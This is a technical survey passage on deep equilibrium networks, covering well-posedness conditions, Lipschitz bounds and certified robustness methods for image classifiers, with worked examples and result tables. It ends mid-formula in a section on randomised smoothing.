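The rule for each unit resembles the KKT conditions for minimising a function with gradient r subject to z ≥ 0. Such a function exists only if W is symmetric, meaning that any two units affect each other equally. The obvious candidate is ½zᵀ(I − W)z − (Ux + b)ᵀz, but its gradient contains ½(W + Wᵀ) in place of W, which removes any asymmetry in the weights.

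Revay and colleagues overlook this restriction. One of their propositions describes solving the network as "equivalent" to solving a strongly convex optimisation problem, without requiring symmetry. Their proof goes through the inclusion, and it establishes the link to the optimisation problem only for symmetric weights. A network with two ReLU units is a counterexample:

z₁ = max(0, z₂ + 1), z₂ = max(0, −z₁ + 1)

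The two-unit example meets the monotonicity condition, and its only fixed point is (1, 0). The effects of the two units on each other are equal and opposite, so they cancel in the optimisation problem, which reduces to minimising ½(z₁² + z₂²) − z₁ − z₂ subject to z ≥ 0. The minimiser is (1, 1). Revay and colleagues also allow a different positive weight for each unit, collected in a diagonal matrix Λ, and ΛW must then be symmetric. No Λ makes it symmetric here, because the two effects have opposite signs. The fixed point still exists and is unique, because the proof that the differential equation is contracting does not use the optimisation problem.

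The difference matters for interpretation. If W is symmetric, the state is the best compromise under a function that one can write down, and the value of that function shows how much better it is than any alternative. Winston and Kolter note that W is typically not symmetric. They build it as

W = (1 − m)I − PᵀP + R − Rᵀ

with a small positive number m and freely learned matrices P and R. Setting R to zero would turn the monDEQ into an optimisation layer, at the price of a narrower choice of weights. *Optimization Induced Equilibrium Networks* (2021) starts from an optimisation problem instead, and *Optimization Induced Equilibrium Networks* (2021) gives as one reason that further properties of the equilibrium are hard to derive from the plain DEQ equation.

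## What can be proved about stability and sensitivity

A DEQ's equation may have no solution or more than one. For example, z = max(0, 1.5z + b) has no solution if b = 1 and two, 0 and 2, if b = −1. When there are two solutions, the output can depend on the solver and where it starts. With b = −1, plain iteration stays at 0 if it starts there, but from 3 it goes to 3.5, then 4.25, and grows without limit. Newton's method goes from 3 to 2 in one step. It makes little sense to ask how far such a network's output moves when the input changes, because the input alone doesn't determine the output.

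The slope of 1.5 causes the problem. The equation can be written as z − max(0, wz + b) = 0. If w is below 1, the left-hand side has slope 1 or 1 − w, both positive, so it rises steadily and crosses zero exactly once. This holds even when w is large and negative. If w is 1 or more, the equation has no solution for any positive b. The well-posedness conditions for larger networks are all attempts to generalize w < 1.

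### Four conditions for exactly one fixed point

The conditions apply to networks of the form z = σ(Wz + Ux + b), where σ acts on each unit separately and has slopes between 0 and 1, as the ReLU and tanh do. Take two states, and let Δz be the difference between them and Δv the difference between the values that went into σ. Because σ never reverses a difference and never enlarges it, every unit i satisfies

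Δzᵢ (Δvᵢ − Δzᵢ) ≥ 0

If both states are fixed points for the same input, then Δv = WΔz. Proving uniqueness means showing that Δz must be zero.

**Perron–Frobenius.** El Ghaoui and colleagues require the largest eigenvalue of |W| to be below 1, where |W| is W with every entry replaced by its absolute value. Since σ never enlarges a difference, |Δz| ≤ |W| |Δz| in every unit. Applying this k times gives |Δz| ≤ |W|ᵏ |Δz|, and |W|ᵏ shrinks to zero as k grows, so Δz = 0. The same inequality shows that plain iteration converges, which proves that a fixed point exists. The condition can reject harmless matrices because it treats an entry of −2 as if it were 2.

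**Monotone.** Adding up the inequality over all units gives Δzᵀ(I − W)Δz ≤ 0. The condition of Winston and Kolter makes the same quantity at least m‖Δz‖², where m is the smallest eigenvalue of I − ½(W + Wᵀ) and must be positive. Both can hold only if Δz = 0. For existence, consider a ReLU network and the damped iteration

z ← max(0, z − α(z − Wz − Ux − b))

The damped iteration has the same fixed points as the network. Before the ReLU, one step multiplies the squared distance between two states by at most 1 − 2αm + α²K², where K is the most that I − W can stretch a vector. This factor is below 1 when α is between 0 and 2m/K², and the ReLU can't increase the distance. The damped iteration is therefore a contraction and has a fixed point.

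**Weighted monotone.** Revay and colleagues multiply each unit's inequality by a positive weight λᵢ before adding. With the weights on the diagonal of a matrix Λ, the condition is that some choice of Λ makes

2Λ − ΛW − WᵀΛ

positive definite. Both halves of the monotone proof still work if distances use the same weights.

**Non-Euclidean contraction.** Jafarpour, Davydov and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Implicit Networks via Non-Euclidean Contractions*, look at the unit that differs most instead of adding up all units. They require positive numbers ηᵢ such that every row of W satisfies

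wᵢᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ |wᵢⱼ| ηⱼ/ηᵢ < 1

Suppose two fixed points differ, and pick the unit where |Δzᵢ|/ηᵢ is largest. The basic inequality gives Δzᵢ² ≤ Δzᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼΔzⱼ, and the right-hand side is at most the row quantity times Δzᵢ². That would make Δzᵢ² smaller than itself, which is impossible, so there is at most one fixed point. Jafarpour and colleagues prove that one exists using an averaged iteration. The diagonal entries keep their signs in the row quantity, so a unit's self-inhibition can be arbitrarily strong.

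Two small matrices show how the conditions differ. The second is the two-unit network from the previous section, whose units affect each other with equal strength and opposite sign.

| Condition | W = [0, 4; 0, −2] | W = [0, 1; −1, 0] |
|---|---|---|
| Perron–Frobenius | fails (eigenvalue 2) | fails (eigenvalue 1) |
| Monotone | fails (m = −0.24) | passes (m = 1) |
| Weighted monotone | passes with λ = (1, 2) | passes with λ = (1, 1) |
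| Non-Euclidean | passes with η = (5, 1) | fails for every η |

For the first matrix, the weights 1 and 2 give [2, −4; −4, 12], which is positive definite because its diagonal entries and its determinant, 8, are positive. With η = (5, 1), the row quantities are 0.8 and −2. Direct inspection also shows that this network is well-posed, because the second unit depends only on itself, through a slope of −2, and then determines the first. El Ghaoui and colleagues prove that a triangular ReLU network is well-posed exactly when every diagonal entry is below 1. For two-unit matrices whose first column is zero, such as this one, the weighted condition holds in exactly the same cases.

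The second matrix fails the non-Euclidean condition because η₂/η₁ and η₁/η₂ can't both be below 1. Every matrix that passes the non-Euclidean condition also passes the weighted one for some choice of weights λ, by the standard theory of diagonally dominant matrices. The weighted condition is therefore the broadest of the four. The non-Euclidean condition is useful in practice because it is easy to enforce. If we subtract from each diagonal entry of any matrix the sum of the absolute values in its row, then add a constant below 1 to the diagonal, the result passes with all ηᵢ equal.

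A unique fixed point is no use if the solver can't find it. The equation z = max(0, −2z + 1) has the single solution 1/3, but plain iteration from 0 goes to 1, back to 0, and so on forever. Averaging the old state with the new one fixes this:

z ← (1 − α)z + α max(0, −2z + 1)

With α = 0.5 the states are 0.5, 0.25, 0.375 and 0.3125, and the error halves at each step. With α = 1/3 the first step gives the exact answer. Jafarpour and colleagues prove that averaging converges under their condition for every α up to 1/(1 + s), where −s is the most negative diagonal entry of W (s is zero if there is none). Here that limit is 1/3, so the guarantee does not cover α = 0.5, even though averaging converges there too.

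### Returning to a fixed point and moving with the input

As explained in the first section, a fixed point can shift substantially when the input changes, even if the state returns to it after a disturbance. For example, when z = max(0, 0.9z + x) and x is positive, only 0.003% of a disturbance to the state remains after 100 passes, but a change in x moves the fixed point by ten times as much.

Making a fixed point attract nearby states more strongly does not necessarily make the network less sensitive to its input. In z = max(0, 0.5z + 100x), each iteration halves any disturbance to the state, but the network magnifies changes in the input by a factor of 200. Conversely, a network can be insensitive to its input even if its fixed point does not attract nearby states. The fixed point of z = max(0, −2z + x) is x/3, so the network shrinks changes in the input to a third of their size, but plain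 iteration moves away from the fixed point.

The general bound on sensitivity has a short proof. Suppose the layer multiplies differences between states by at most a, which is below 1, and differences between inputs by at most u. The fixed points z and z′ for two inputs x and x′ then satisfy

‖z − z′‖ ≤ a‖z − z′‖ + u‖x − x′‖

‖z − z′‖ ≤ u/(1 − a) × ‖x − x′‖

Jafarpour and colleagues prove the second line under a weaker requirement. They replace a with the largest of their row quantities, or with zero if all are negative, so the bound also covers networks where plain iteration fails. Although a < 1 is enough to prove convergence, a useful robustness guarantee requires a to be well below 1 and u to be modest. Ordinary DEQ training tends to raise the spectral radius of J, which can make the network more sensitive and slower to solve.

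### From a Lipschitz bound to a certificate

The Lipschitz constant of a network is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input. Revay and colleagues found a way to fix an upper bound L on it before training. Let y = Cz be the scores the network assigns to the possible classes. Their condition strengthens the weighted one, by requiring that

2Λ − ΛW − WᵀΛ − (CᵀC + ΛUUᵀΛ)/L

be positive definite. To see why this works, take two inputs that differ by Δx, so that Δv = WΔz + UΔx. Multiply the basic inequality for each unit by 2λᵢ and add:

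2ΔzᵀΛUΔx ≥ Δzᵀ(2Λ − ΛW − WᵀΛ)Δz

By the condition, the right-hand side is at least (‖Δy‖² + ‖UᵀΛΔz‖²)/L. The left-hand side is at most ‖UᵀΛΔz‖²/L + L‖Δx‖², because 2pᵀq ≤ ‖p‖²/L + L‖q‖² for any two vectors p and q. The term ‖UᵀΛΔz‖²/L appears on both sides and drops out, which leaves

‖Δy‖²/L ≤ L‖Δx‖², so ‖Δy‖ ≤ L‖Δx‖

For the one-number network z = max(0, az + x) with output z, the condition holds for every L above 1/(1 − a). This bound equals the network's exact sensitivity, which is 10 for a = 0.9 and 1/3 for a = −2. In larger networks there is usually a gap between the bound and the true constant, which the next section measures.

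Any network that passes the weighted condition has some finite bound, because the extra terms fade away as L grows. But that bound may be far too large to be useful. To choose L in advance, Revay and colleagues build W as

W = I − Λ⁻¹( (CᵀC + ΛUUᵀΛ)/(2L) + VᵀV + εI + S )

where V is any matrix, S is any matrix with Sᵀ = −S, and ε is a small positive number. Substituting this W into the condition leaves 2VᵀV + 2εI, which is always positive definite. Training can therefore adjust Λ, C, U, V and S freely and never break the guarantee. With Λ = I and without the term in L, the formula reduces to the monDEQ.

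A Lipschitz bound becomes a certificate once one knows how far apart the scores are. Call the gap between the highest score and the runner-up the margin. If the vector of scores moves by a distance r, the gap can shrink by at most √2 r, which happens when the top score falls by r/√2 and the runner-up rises by the same amount. A perturbation of length ‖δ‖ moves the scores by at most L‖δ‖, so the answer can't change as long as

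‖δ‖ < margin / (√2 L)

*Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) states this formula for a family of distance measures. If the scores are 4.0, 1.5 and 0.3 and L is 5, the margin is 2.5 and the certified radius is 2.5/(√2 × 5), or 0.35. With the same scores and L = 1, the radius would be 1.77. A small L doesn't guarantee a large radius, because dividing all the scores by ten divides both L and the margin by ten and leaves the radius unchanged.

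The guarantee also depends on how the size of a perturbation is measured. Jafarpour and colleagues argue that ordinary length is the wrong measure when an attacker can change every pixel a little, as is often the case. In an image of 28 × 28 pixels, changing every pixel by e makes a perturbation of length 28e, so a radius of 0.35 protects against changes of only about 0.013 per pixel, where 0 is black and 1 is white. Their own bound limits the largest change in any score to L times the largest change in any pixel, where L now stands for this new ratio. The top score can fall and the runner-up rise by that full amount at once, so the radius is margin/(2L).

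These certificates apply to the exact fixed point, but a solver returns only an approximation. For monDEQs, the monotone condition also bounds this error. The distance from the computed state to the fixed point is at most the remaining error in the monotone inclusion divided by m. *Quantization Robustness of Monotone Operator Equilibrium Networks* (Li, Leong and Chaffey, 2026) uses this bound. With m = 0.2, a remaining error of 0.001 means the computed state is within 0.005 of the fixed point. A careful certificate would reduce the margin by the effect of this distance on the scores.

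### Rounded weights and controllers

Li and colleagues mainly study a different disturbance, the rounding of weights. Cheap hardware stores weights with few bits, which changes W by some matrix ΔW. Let ‖ΔW‖ be the largest factor by which ΔW can stretch a vector. Rounding lowers m by at most ‖ΔW‖, so the rounded network is guaranteed to have exactly one fixed point if ‖ΔW‖ < m. The fixed point then moves by at most ‖ΔW‖/m times the length of the new fixed point.

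Li and colleagues tested this on a monDEQ with 100 hidden units that classified 98.22% of MNIST digits correctly and had m = 0.227. With weights rounded to 8 bits, ‖ΔW‖ was 0.035, accuracy was 98.24%, and according to the theory the fixed point could move by at most 18% of its original length. With 6 to 16 bits, the fixed point actually moved 3 to 10 times less than the bound allowed. With 3 and 4 bits, ‖ΔW‖ was 5.4 and 2.7 times m, and the solver did not converge within 2,000 steps. With 5 bits the ratio was 1.25, and the solver converged, but in about 1,730 steps instead of 424. They describe a transition at the predicted threshold, a ratio of 1, but in their data it falls between 1.25 and 2.7. The 5-bit network converged because its actual m after rounding was still positive, at 0.045. Training with rounded weights from the start made the 4-bit network converge too, with m = 0.006 and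 an accuracy of 96.78%.

A positive m is sufficient for well-posedness but not necessary, although the paper calls it "both necessary and sufficient". The weight matrix [0, 4; 0, −2] has a negative m but still gives one fixed point for every input. So the failure of the 4-bit network, where m fell to −0.142, shows that the solver broke down, but not whether the fixed point had disappeared.

*Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* (Calafiore and El Ghaoui, 2026) applies such guarantees to controllers, which use measurements of a physical system to choose the action applied to it. The Perron–Frobenius condition ensures that the controller has exactly one action for each measurement, and it bounds how quickly the action can change with the measurement. A second test is whether there is a quadratic function of the system's state that shrinks at every step. If there is, the system returns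 to rest from any starting state. A variant of this test bounds the total control cost.

The worked example is the system xₖ₊₁ = 1.2xₖ + uₖ, whose state grows without limit if the action u stays at zero. The controller has two hidden units, and its matrix W = [0.3, 0.2; 0.2, 0.3] has a Perron–Frobenius eigenvalue of 0.5. The sensitivity formula gives a bound of 2.8 for this controller, whose true sensitivity is 1.22. The certified cost is 1.30 times the square of the starting state, and the actual cost is 1.074 times that square. Setting W to zero, which makes the controller an ordinary explicit network, raises the actual cost only to 1.079 times the square.

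The paper's strongest theorem considers the system xₖ₊₁ = 1.5xₖ + uₖ, where the action u must stay between −1 and 1. It proves that a neural controller has a lower cost than any linear controller of finite size, even one with memory. That neural controller applies −1.5x, cut off at the limits. Because it has W = 0, the theorem supports nonlinear control but gives no reason to prefer implicit layers. The stability test concerns whether a disturbed state returns, and Calafiore and El Ghaoui list margins against disturbances among the open problems.

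### Expressive power and its price

Limiting a network's sensitivity also limits the functions it can represent. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Expressive Power of Implicit Models*, argue that this gives up the main advantage of implicit models. Their leading example is the function 1/x for x between 0 and 1, which becomes infinitely steep near 0. It is the fixed point of a very tame layer,

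f(z; x) = z − α(xz − 1)

with α between 0 and 1. Each pass multiplies the distance to 1/x by 1 − αx. Take α = 0.5, x = 0.1 and a start at z = 0. After one pass the state is 0.5 whatever x is, so its slope with respect to x is zero. After 10 passes the slope is −8.6, after 100 it is −96, and at the fixed point it is −100. The additional passes bring the answer closer to 1/x, and they make it more sensitive for the same reason.

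Liu and colleagues characterise this exactly. They call a layer regular if it meets two requirements. For any fixed state, its output changes with the input at a bounded rate, which may grow in proportion to the size of the state. For any fixed input, it is a contraction in the state, by a factor that varies continuously with the input. The fixed points of regular layers can represent every locally Lipschitz function on a bounded domain, and no others. Such a function has bounded slopes near each input, but its slopes may grow without limit across the domain, as those of 1/x do when x approaches 0. Regular layers can represent these functions because the contraction factor can approach 1 where the function is steep. A network of the form σ(Wz + Ux + b) that meets any of the four conditions can't represent functions with unbounded slopes, because its W is the same for every input and a single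 Lipschitz bound holds everywhere.

The theorem proves that a suitable layer exists, but not that training will find it. Liu and colleagues address training with experiments in image reconstruction, scientific computing, operations research and language-model reasoning. In all four, sensitivity rose with the number of iterations and the solutions improved. They conclude that the task itself requires this sensitivity, since any accurate model must follow a steep target, and they advise building in knowledge of the problem instead of a global Lipschitz bound. This argument is convincing for a task like computing 1/x, but much less so for recognising images, where changes too small to see should not alter the right answer. Knowledge of the problem may well help there too, but it doesn't provide a provable guarantee of robustness.

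Building a network from Lipschitz-bounded layers can limit its certified robustness. Zhang and colleagues study explicit networks in which no layer can increase the largest change in any coordinate. Their inputs consist of d values that are each 0 or 1, with labels that follow a simple rule such as "at least one value is 1". For every such rule, there is a dataset on which none of these networks can have a certified radius above 1/(2d) per coordinate. A nearest-neighbour classifier with the same Lipschitz constant reaches 1/2, so the limit comes from the architecture rather than the Lipschitz bound itself. The proof covers only explicit layers and does not settle whether Lipschitz-bounded equilibrium networks have the same limit.

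Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Separation and Bias of Deep Equilibrium Models on Expressivity and Learning Dynamics*, prove that some DEQs are very hard for shallower explicit networks to approximate. A ReLU network divides its inputs into regions and is linear on each. A DEQ with m units can have up to 2ᵐ regions, far more than a shallow network of moderate width can have. For m = 400, one of their DEQs computes a function that no plain ReLU network with 20 layers of up to 524,288 units each can match to within an average error of 1/16.

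But networks with this many regions need not be implicit in any interesting sense. With two units and an input between 0 and 1, one can write

z₁ = max(0, x − 0.5)

z₂ = max(0, 2x − 4z₁ − 0.5)

y = 4x − 8z₁ − 4z₂

The output goes from 0 up to 1, down to 0, up to 1 and down again, so it has four linear pieces. Each further unit of the same kind doubles the number of pieces. No unit depends on itself or on a later one, so this is an explicit network with skip connections, computed in a single pass. The higher region count is therefore an advantage of deep networks with skip connections over shallow ones without them, whether or not they use a solver. The extra pieces also make the network less robust. With ten units, the output has 1,024 pieces, and changing the input by a thousandth can change the output from 0 to 1.

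Their other separation result concerns the steepness of a function directly. For inputs with d coordinates, set δ = 2⁻ᵈ and consider the equation

z = (x₁ − δ)z + ½δx₁

With d = 20, the solution rises from 0.25 to 0.5 as x₁ increases by about one millionth, from 1 − δ to 1. Explicit networks of bounded depth and limited width need weights that grow exponentially with d to approximate this function. A DEQ can approximate it to within ε everywhere with at most 5/ε units and weights no larger than 2/ε. Wu and colleagues suggest that DEQs may be better at learning functions with such rapid changes. If so, their expressive advantage is the same sensitivity to small input changes that an attacker exploits.

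The third result comes from *Deep Equilibrium Models are Almost Equivalent to Not-so-deep Explicit Models* (Ling, Li and colleagues, 2024), which studies very wide DEQs with random weights small enough to make the layer a contraction. The paper compares networks using two tables, each with an entry for every pair of inputs. The conjugate kernel records how similar the hidden states are. The neural tangent kernel records how much a training step on one input changes the prediction for the other. In sufficiently wide networks trained with small steps, this second kernel determines the course of training. The inputs are drawn from a Gaussian mixture, a set of bell-shaped clusters, and have about as many dimensions as there are examples.

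In this setting, a DEQ's conjugate kernel depends on its activation function and the variance of its weights only through four numbers. An explicit network can reproduce all four if its activation function is designed to do so. Ling and colleagues show that one hidden layer is enough to match a tanh DEQ, while a ReLU DEQ takes two. The designed networks performed about as well as the DEQs on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10.

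Ling and colleagues' result does not contradict the separation results, because it describes typical random weights, while the separation results concern specially chosen ones. It gives no reason to expect wide DEQs trained in this regime to be more robust than shallow networks. It also does not prove that the two are equally robust, because the kernels match on inputs drawn at random from the mixture, while an attacker chooses inputs deliberately.

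### Networks outside the conditions

Ordinary DEQs are not designed to satisfy any of the four conditions. Winston and Kolter note that many layers meet the monotone condition when training begins, but that W normally leaves the permitted range during training. DEQ transformers don't even have the form σ(Wz + Ux + b), because attention multiplies parts of the state by one another. A network that fails all four conditions may still have exactly one fixed point for every input, but there is no proof that it does.

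For such a network, the implicit function theorem still gives a local guarantee. If I − J is invertible at a fixed point, a sufficiently small change of input moves the fixed point smoothly, at the rate (I − J)⁻¹ ∂f/∂x. The theorem doesn't bound how small the change must be. In the earlier example z = max(0, 1.5z + b), now with b = −0.01, the state 0 is a fixed point and nearby states return to it. Its slope with respect to b is zero, so it is perfectly robust by any local measure, and an attacker using the gradient would have no direction to follow. Yet if b rises by 0.02, no fixed point is left and plain iteration grows without limit.

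## Certificates computed for trained networks

A Lipschitz bound is useful only if it is small compared with the trained network's margins. The usual measure of success is certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which a certificate covers every perturbation up to a stated size. Correctness is part of the measure because a certificate shows only that an answer is stable. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with built-in Lipschitz bounds, points out that a certificate for a confidently wrong answer guarantees only that the network stays wrong.

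### Fixing the Lipschitz constant in advance

Revay and colleagues trained equilibrium networks with 80 hidden units on MNIST. One had unconstrained weights, one was a monDEQ, and the others had Lipschitz bounds between 0.2 and 5, enforced by the parameterisation from the previous section. For comparison, they trained explicit networks with Lipschitz margin training, a 2018 method that penalises sensitivity. They attacked the test images with perturbations of length up to 5 and up to 10. A perturbation of length 5, spread evenly over the image, changes each pixel by 0.18. The attacks also gave an observed Lipschitz constant, a lower bound on the true one.

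| Network | Proved bound | Observed constant | Error, no attack | Error, up to 5 | Error, up to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained equilibrium | – | 239 | 2.08% | 48.75% | 77.9% |
| monDEQ | – | 7.75 | 2.04% | 55.8% | 88.6% |
| Equilibrium, bounded | 5 | 2.91 | 1.81% | 46.4% | 95.4% |
| Equilibrium, bounded | 1 | 0.865 | 2.36% | 19.4% | 85.5% |
| Equilibrium, bounded | 0.8 | 0.715 | 2.59% | 17.4% | 80.1% |
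| Equilibrium, bounded | 0.2 | 0.184 | 7.41% | 14.4% | 42.6% |
| Explicit, weak penalty | – | 17.5 | 2.3% | 59.4% | 88.1% |
| Explicit, strong penalty | – | 3.10 | 12.23% | 78.4% | 98.9% |

Among the networks with a Lipschitz bound, those with smaller bounds made fewer errors under attack, but lowering the bound below 5 increased errors on unattacked inputs. The bounds were also tight, as the network bounded at 0.8 reached 0.715, 89% of its limit. Every equilibrium network that was timed took 14 to 16 seconds per pass over the training data, with or without a bound. By contrast, an earlier method for imposing a Lipschitz bound on explicit networks had made training almost fifty times slower.

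Across different designs, however, the Lipschitz constant is a poor predictor of robustness. The unconstrained network outperformed the monDEQ under both attacks, although its observed constant is 31 times as large. At the larger perturbation size, it also outperformed the network bounded at 0.8. One possible reason is that a Lipschitz constant describes the steepest point in the whole input space, which may be far from most images. The unconstrained network may also have had larger margins. The attack was also weak. It took a single step along the gradient at the clean image, which may miss a network's very steep regions, so a stronger attack could change the ranking.

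Revay and colleagues did not compute certified accuracy. The unconstrained network's Lipschitz constant is at least 239, so a margin of 10 would give a certified radius of at most 0.03. With a Lipschitz bound of 0.8, the same margin would give a radius of 8.8. The unconstrained network may resist this attack fairly well, but a global Lipschitz bound could never prove much about its robustness.

They also tested convolutional networks on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Without an attack, a bound of 2 raised the error from 19.5% for the monDEQ to 22.75%. It lowered the error from 40% to 37% for perturbations up to 5, and from 72% to 56% for perturbations up to 10. The bound was looser here, as the largest constant they observed was 0.8.

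### Certifying a monDEQ after training

A monDEQ has a Lipschitz bound even if nobody chose one in advance. Pabbaraju, Winston and Kolter (2021), in *Estimating Lipschitz Constants of Monotone Deep Equilibrium Models*, derived it from the monotonicity parameter m:

L ≤ ‖C‖ ‖U‖ / m

Here ‖C‖ and ‖U‖ are the largest factors by which the output and input matrices can stretch a vector. For a scalar ReLU network, the formula again gives the exact sensitivity. It takes almost no computation, and it does not get worse with depth the way bounds for explicit networks usually do.

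Chen, Magron and colleagues (2021), in *Semialgebraic Representation of Monotone Deep Equilibrium Models and Applications to Certification*, applied this formula to a monDEQ with 87 hidden units, trained on MNIST with m = 20. It gave a bound of 4.80, which half an hour of optimisation lowered only to 4.67. The formula does much worse when the limit applies to each pixel separately. Because it is stated for Euclidean lengths, converting it to a per-pixel limit multiplies the bound by 28, the square root of the number of pixels. Measuring the output matrix by the largest change in any one score adds another factor of about 6. The resulting bound was 824, compared with 109 from direct optimisation.

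Chen and colleagues divide pixel values by 0.308, so a change of 0.01 per pixel becomes 0.032. With a bound of 824, each score could move by up to 27, so the top score must lead the next by at least 53 to certify a prediction. None of the 100 test images had that margin. With a bound of 109, the required margin is 7.1, and 24 images met it.

Their most precise method drops the global constant and examines one image at a time. It looks for the perturbation that most favours a wrong class over the right one. If the wrong class stays behind even in the worst case, and this holds for every wrong class, the image is certified. The difficulty is that the search must consider only states that are fixed points. For a ReLU network, Chen and colleagues write this requirement in a form equivalent to the monotone inclusion described earlier. With v = Wz + Ux + b, every unit must satisfy

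z(z − v) = 0, z ≥ v and z ≥ 0

The products of unknowns make the exact search intractable, so Chen and colleagues relax it. They treat each product as a new unknown and require only that the matrix of all products be positive semidefinite, as the matrix of true products always is. The result is a semidefinite programme, a convex problem that standard software can solve. Because the relaxed problem also allows some impossible states, its answer can overstate the network's vulnerability but never understate it.

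The network z = max(0, 0.5z + x) with x between 0.9 and 1.1 shows how this works. The largest possible state is 2.2. Write Z, X and Y for the products z², x² and xz. The fixed-point conditions become Z = 2Y and z ≥ 2x, and the limit on the input becomes X ≤ 2x − 0.99. Positive semidefiniteness implies z² ≤ Z and Y² ≤ XZ. Substituting Y = Z/2 into the last inequality gives Z ≤ 4X, and therefore

z² ≤ Z ≤ 4X ≤ 8x − 3.96 ≤ 4z − 3.96

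This rearranges to (z − 2)² ≤ 0.04, so z is at most 2.2. In this case the relaxation loses nothing.

Chen and colleagues also tried an intermediate method, which encloses all reachable scores in one ellipsoid and checks whether any point in it would give a different answer. The table shows the share of the 100 images that each method certified, and the share on which projected gradient descent found no error.

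| Perturbation | Image by image | Ellipsoid | Optimised Lipschitz bound | Attack failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length 0.1 | 99% | 99% | 91% | 99% |
| 0.01 per pixel | 99% | 92% | 24% | 99% |
| 0.05 per pixel | 24% | 0% | 0% | 82% |
| 0.1 per pixel | 0% | 0% | 0% | 15% |

For the two smallest perturbations, the image-by-image method certifies the same share of images as survive the attack, so the true share of robust images is known exactly. At 0.05 per pixel, that share could be anywhere between 24% and 82%. On a laptop, the image-by-image method took about 1,350 seconds per image and the ellipsoid method 500, while the Lipschitz bound took 1,500 seconds once for all images.

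Chen and colleagues conclude that monDEQs are much less robust to per-pixel perturbations than to perturbations limited in Euclidean length, but the perturbations they compare differ greatly in size. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.1 makes a perturbation of length 2.8, which is 28 times the length limit of 0.1 they compare it with. The network withstood per-pixel changes of 0.01, which can have a length of 0.28, on 99% of the images.

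They also argue that DEQs suit this analysis because DEQs have only one layer, which helps if that layer is small. But a DEQ that imitates a deep explicit network needs as many units as all of that network's layers combined, and the semidefinite programme grows with the number of units. The solver could handle matrices with up to about 5,000 rows, but the programme for the Lipschitz bound needs more than 6,000 even for the small colour images of CIFAR-10.

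### Following whole sets of states

Interval bound propagation is much cheaper. It computes a lower and an upper limit for every unit, given limits on the inputs. In an explicit network the limits pass through one layer after another and tend to spread at each. In a DEQ they pass through the same layer indefinitely, so they are useful only if they settle down. Wei and Kolter (2022), in *Certified Robustness for Deep Equilibrium Models via Interval Bound Propagation*, showed that the limits can themselves be the fixed point of a second equilibrium equation. Li, Wang and Lin (2022), in *CerDEQ*, use the same idea. Split W into its positive entries W⁺ and its negative entries W⁻, and U likewise. The upper limits h and lower limits l then solve

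h = σ(W⁺h + W⁻l + U⁺x_high + U⁻x_low + b)

l = σ(W⁺l + W⁻h + U⁺x_low + U⁻x_high + b)

Negative weights swap the limits, since a unit is at its highest when the units that inhibit it are at their lowest.

If z = max(0, −0.5z + x) and x is between 0.9 and 1.1, the fixed point is x/1.5, so the state lies between 0.6 and 0.733. The equations for the limits, h = 1.1 − 0.5l and l = 0.9 − 0.5h, give l = 0.467 and h = 0.867, a range three times as wide as the true one. The upper limit combines the highest input with the lowest state, although the input and the state always rise together.

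The method can fail when the slope is −2 instead of −0.5. The network is still well-posed, with a state between 0.3 and 0.367, but one solution of the two equations has an "upper" limit of 0.23, below its "lower" limit of 0.43. Li and colleagues rule this out by requiring that |W|, the matrix of absolute values, shrink every vector. This requirement is stricter than the Perron–Frobenius condition, so interval certificates exclude networks with the strong inhibition that the monotone condition allows.

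Because the limits take little computation, a network can be trained to keep them narrow. CerDEQ does this with three equilibrium layers. After each update, the training procedure moves W to a nearby matrix with orthogonal rows and then scales it down until the condition on |W| holds. The comparison below is for CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. All networks trained for 70 passes over the data, and the figures are averages over five runs.

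| Network | Accuracy, no perturbation | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain 7-layer convolutional network | 43.4% | 31.2% |
| Wide ResNet | 43.3% | 31.2% |
| ResNeXt | 40.7% | 29.4% |
| CerDEQ | 46.6% | 32.8% |

CerDEQ has as many weights as the plain network and does better on both measures, though it still misclassifies more than half of the unperturbed images. With 200 passes, its certified accuracy rises to about 35%, compared with 33.1% for Wei and Kolter's version after 280 passes. On Tiny ImageNet, which has more classes and larger images, CerDEQ's certified accuracy is only 5.55%.

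Li and colleagues attribute the advantage to a DEQ's infinite depth, which does not widen the limits the way extra explicit layers do. However, their scaling means that passes after the first have little effect. In a fully connected layer with 400 units, each pass shrinks differences between states by a factor of at least 20. The second pass therefore changes the state by at most 5% of its length, and the third by at most 0.25%, so the layer is close to an explicit one with a small correction. CerDEQ also differs from the explicit networks in its orthogonal weights and its initialisation, so its lead of 1.6 percentage points over the plain network may have little to do with fixed points.

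Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Effective Certification of Monotone Deep Equilibrium Models*, get tighter limits with abstract interpretation, a technique from software verification that runs a programme on whole sets of values at once. They apply one solver step to a closed, convex set of states for every permitted input. If the results all lie inside the original set, that set must contain the fixed point for each of those inputs. For example, with z = max(0, −0.5z + x) and x between 0.9 and 1.1, one step takes the states from 0.4 to 0.9 into the range from 0.45 to 0.9. This proves that every fixed point lies between 0.45 and 0.9, without running the solver to convergence.

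The shape of the set matters a great deal. For the slope of −2, the damped step with α = 1/3 is

z ← (2/3)z + (1/3)(x − 2z)

as long as x − 2z is positive. Start with states between 0.2 and 0.4. Interval arithmetic treats the two occurrences of z as unrelated and returns the range from 0.17 to 0.5, which does not fit inside the first. A calculation that remembers they are the same number sees them cancel and returns x/3, or exactly 0.3 to 0.367. In many dimensions, shapes that keep track of such relations make it expensive to check whether one set lies inside another. Müller and colleagues contribute a shape for which the check is efficient, along with results on how a monDEQ's solver acts on sets. They describe the outcome as the first verifier for monDEQs that is both precise and scalable, and Tong Chen's own page on the semialgebraic certificates names it as the state of the art.

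### Certifying by majority vote

All of these methods need a special form of DEQ. Randomised smoothing works for any classifier, including DEQs with no guarantee of a unique fixed point, because it certifies a different classifier built from the original. The smoothed classifier adds random Gaussian noise to the image many times, classifies every noisy copy and returns the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the top class wins with probability p above one half, no perturbation shorter than

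R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

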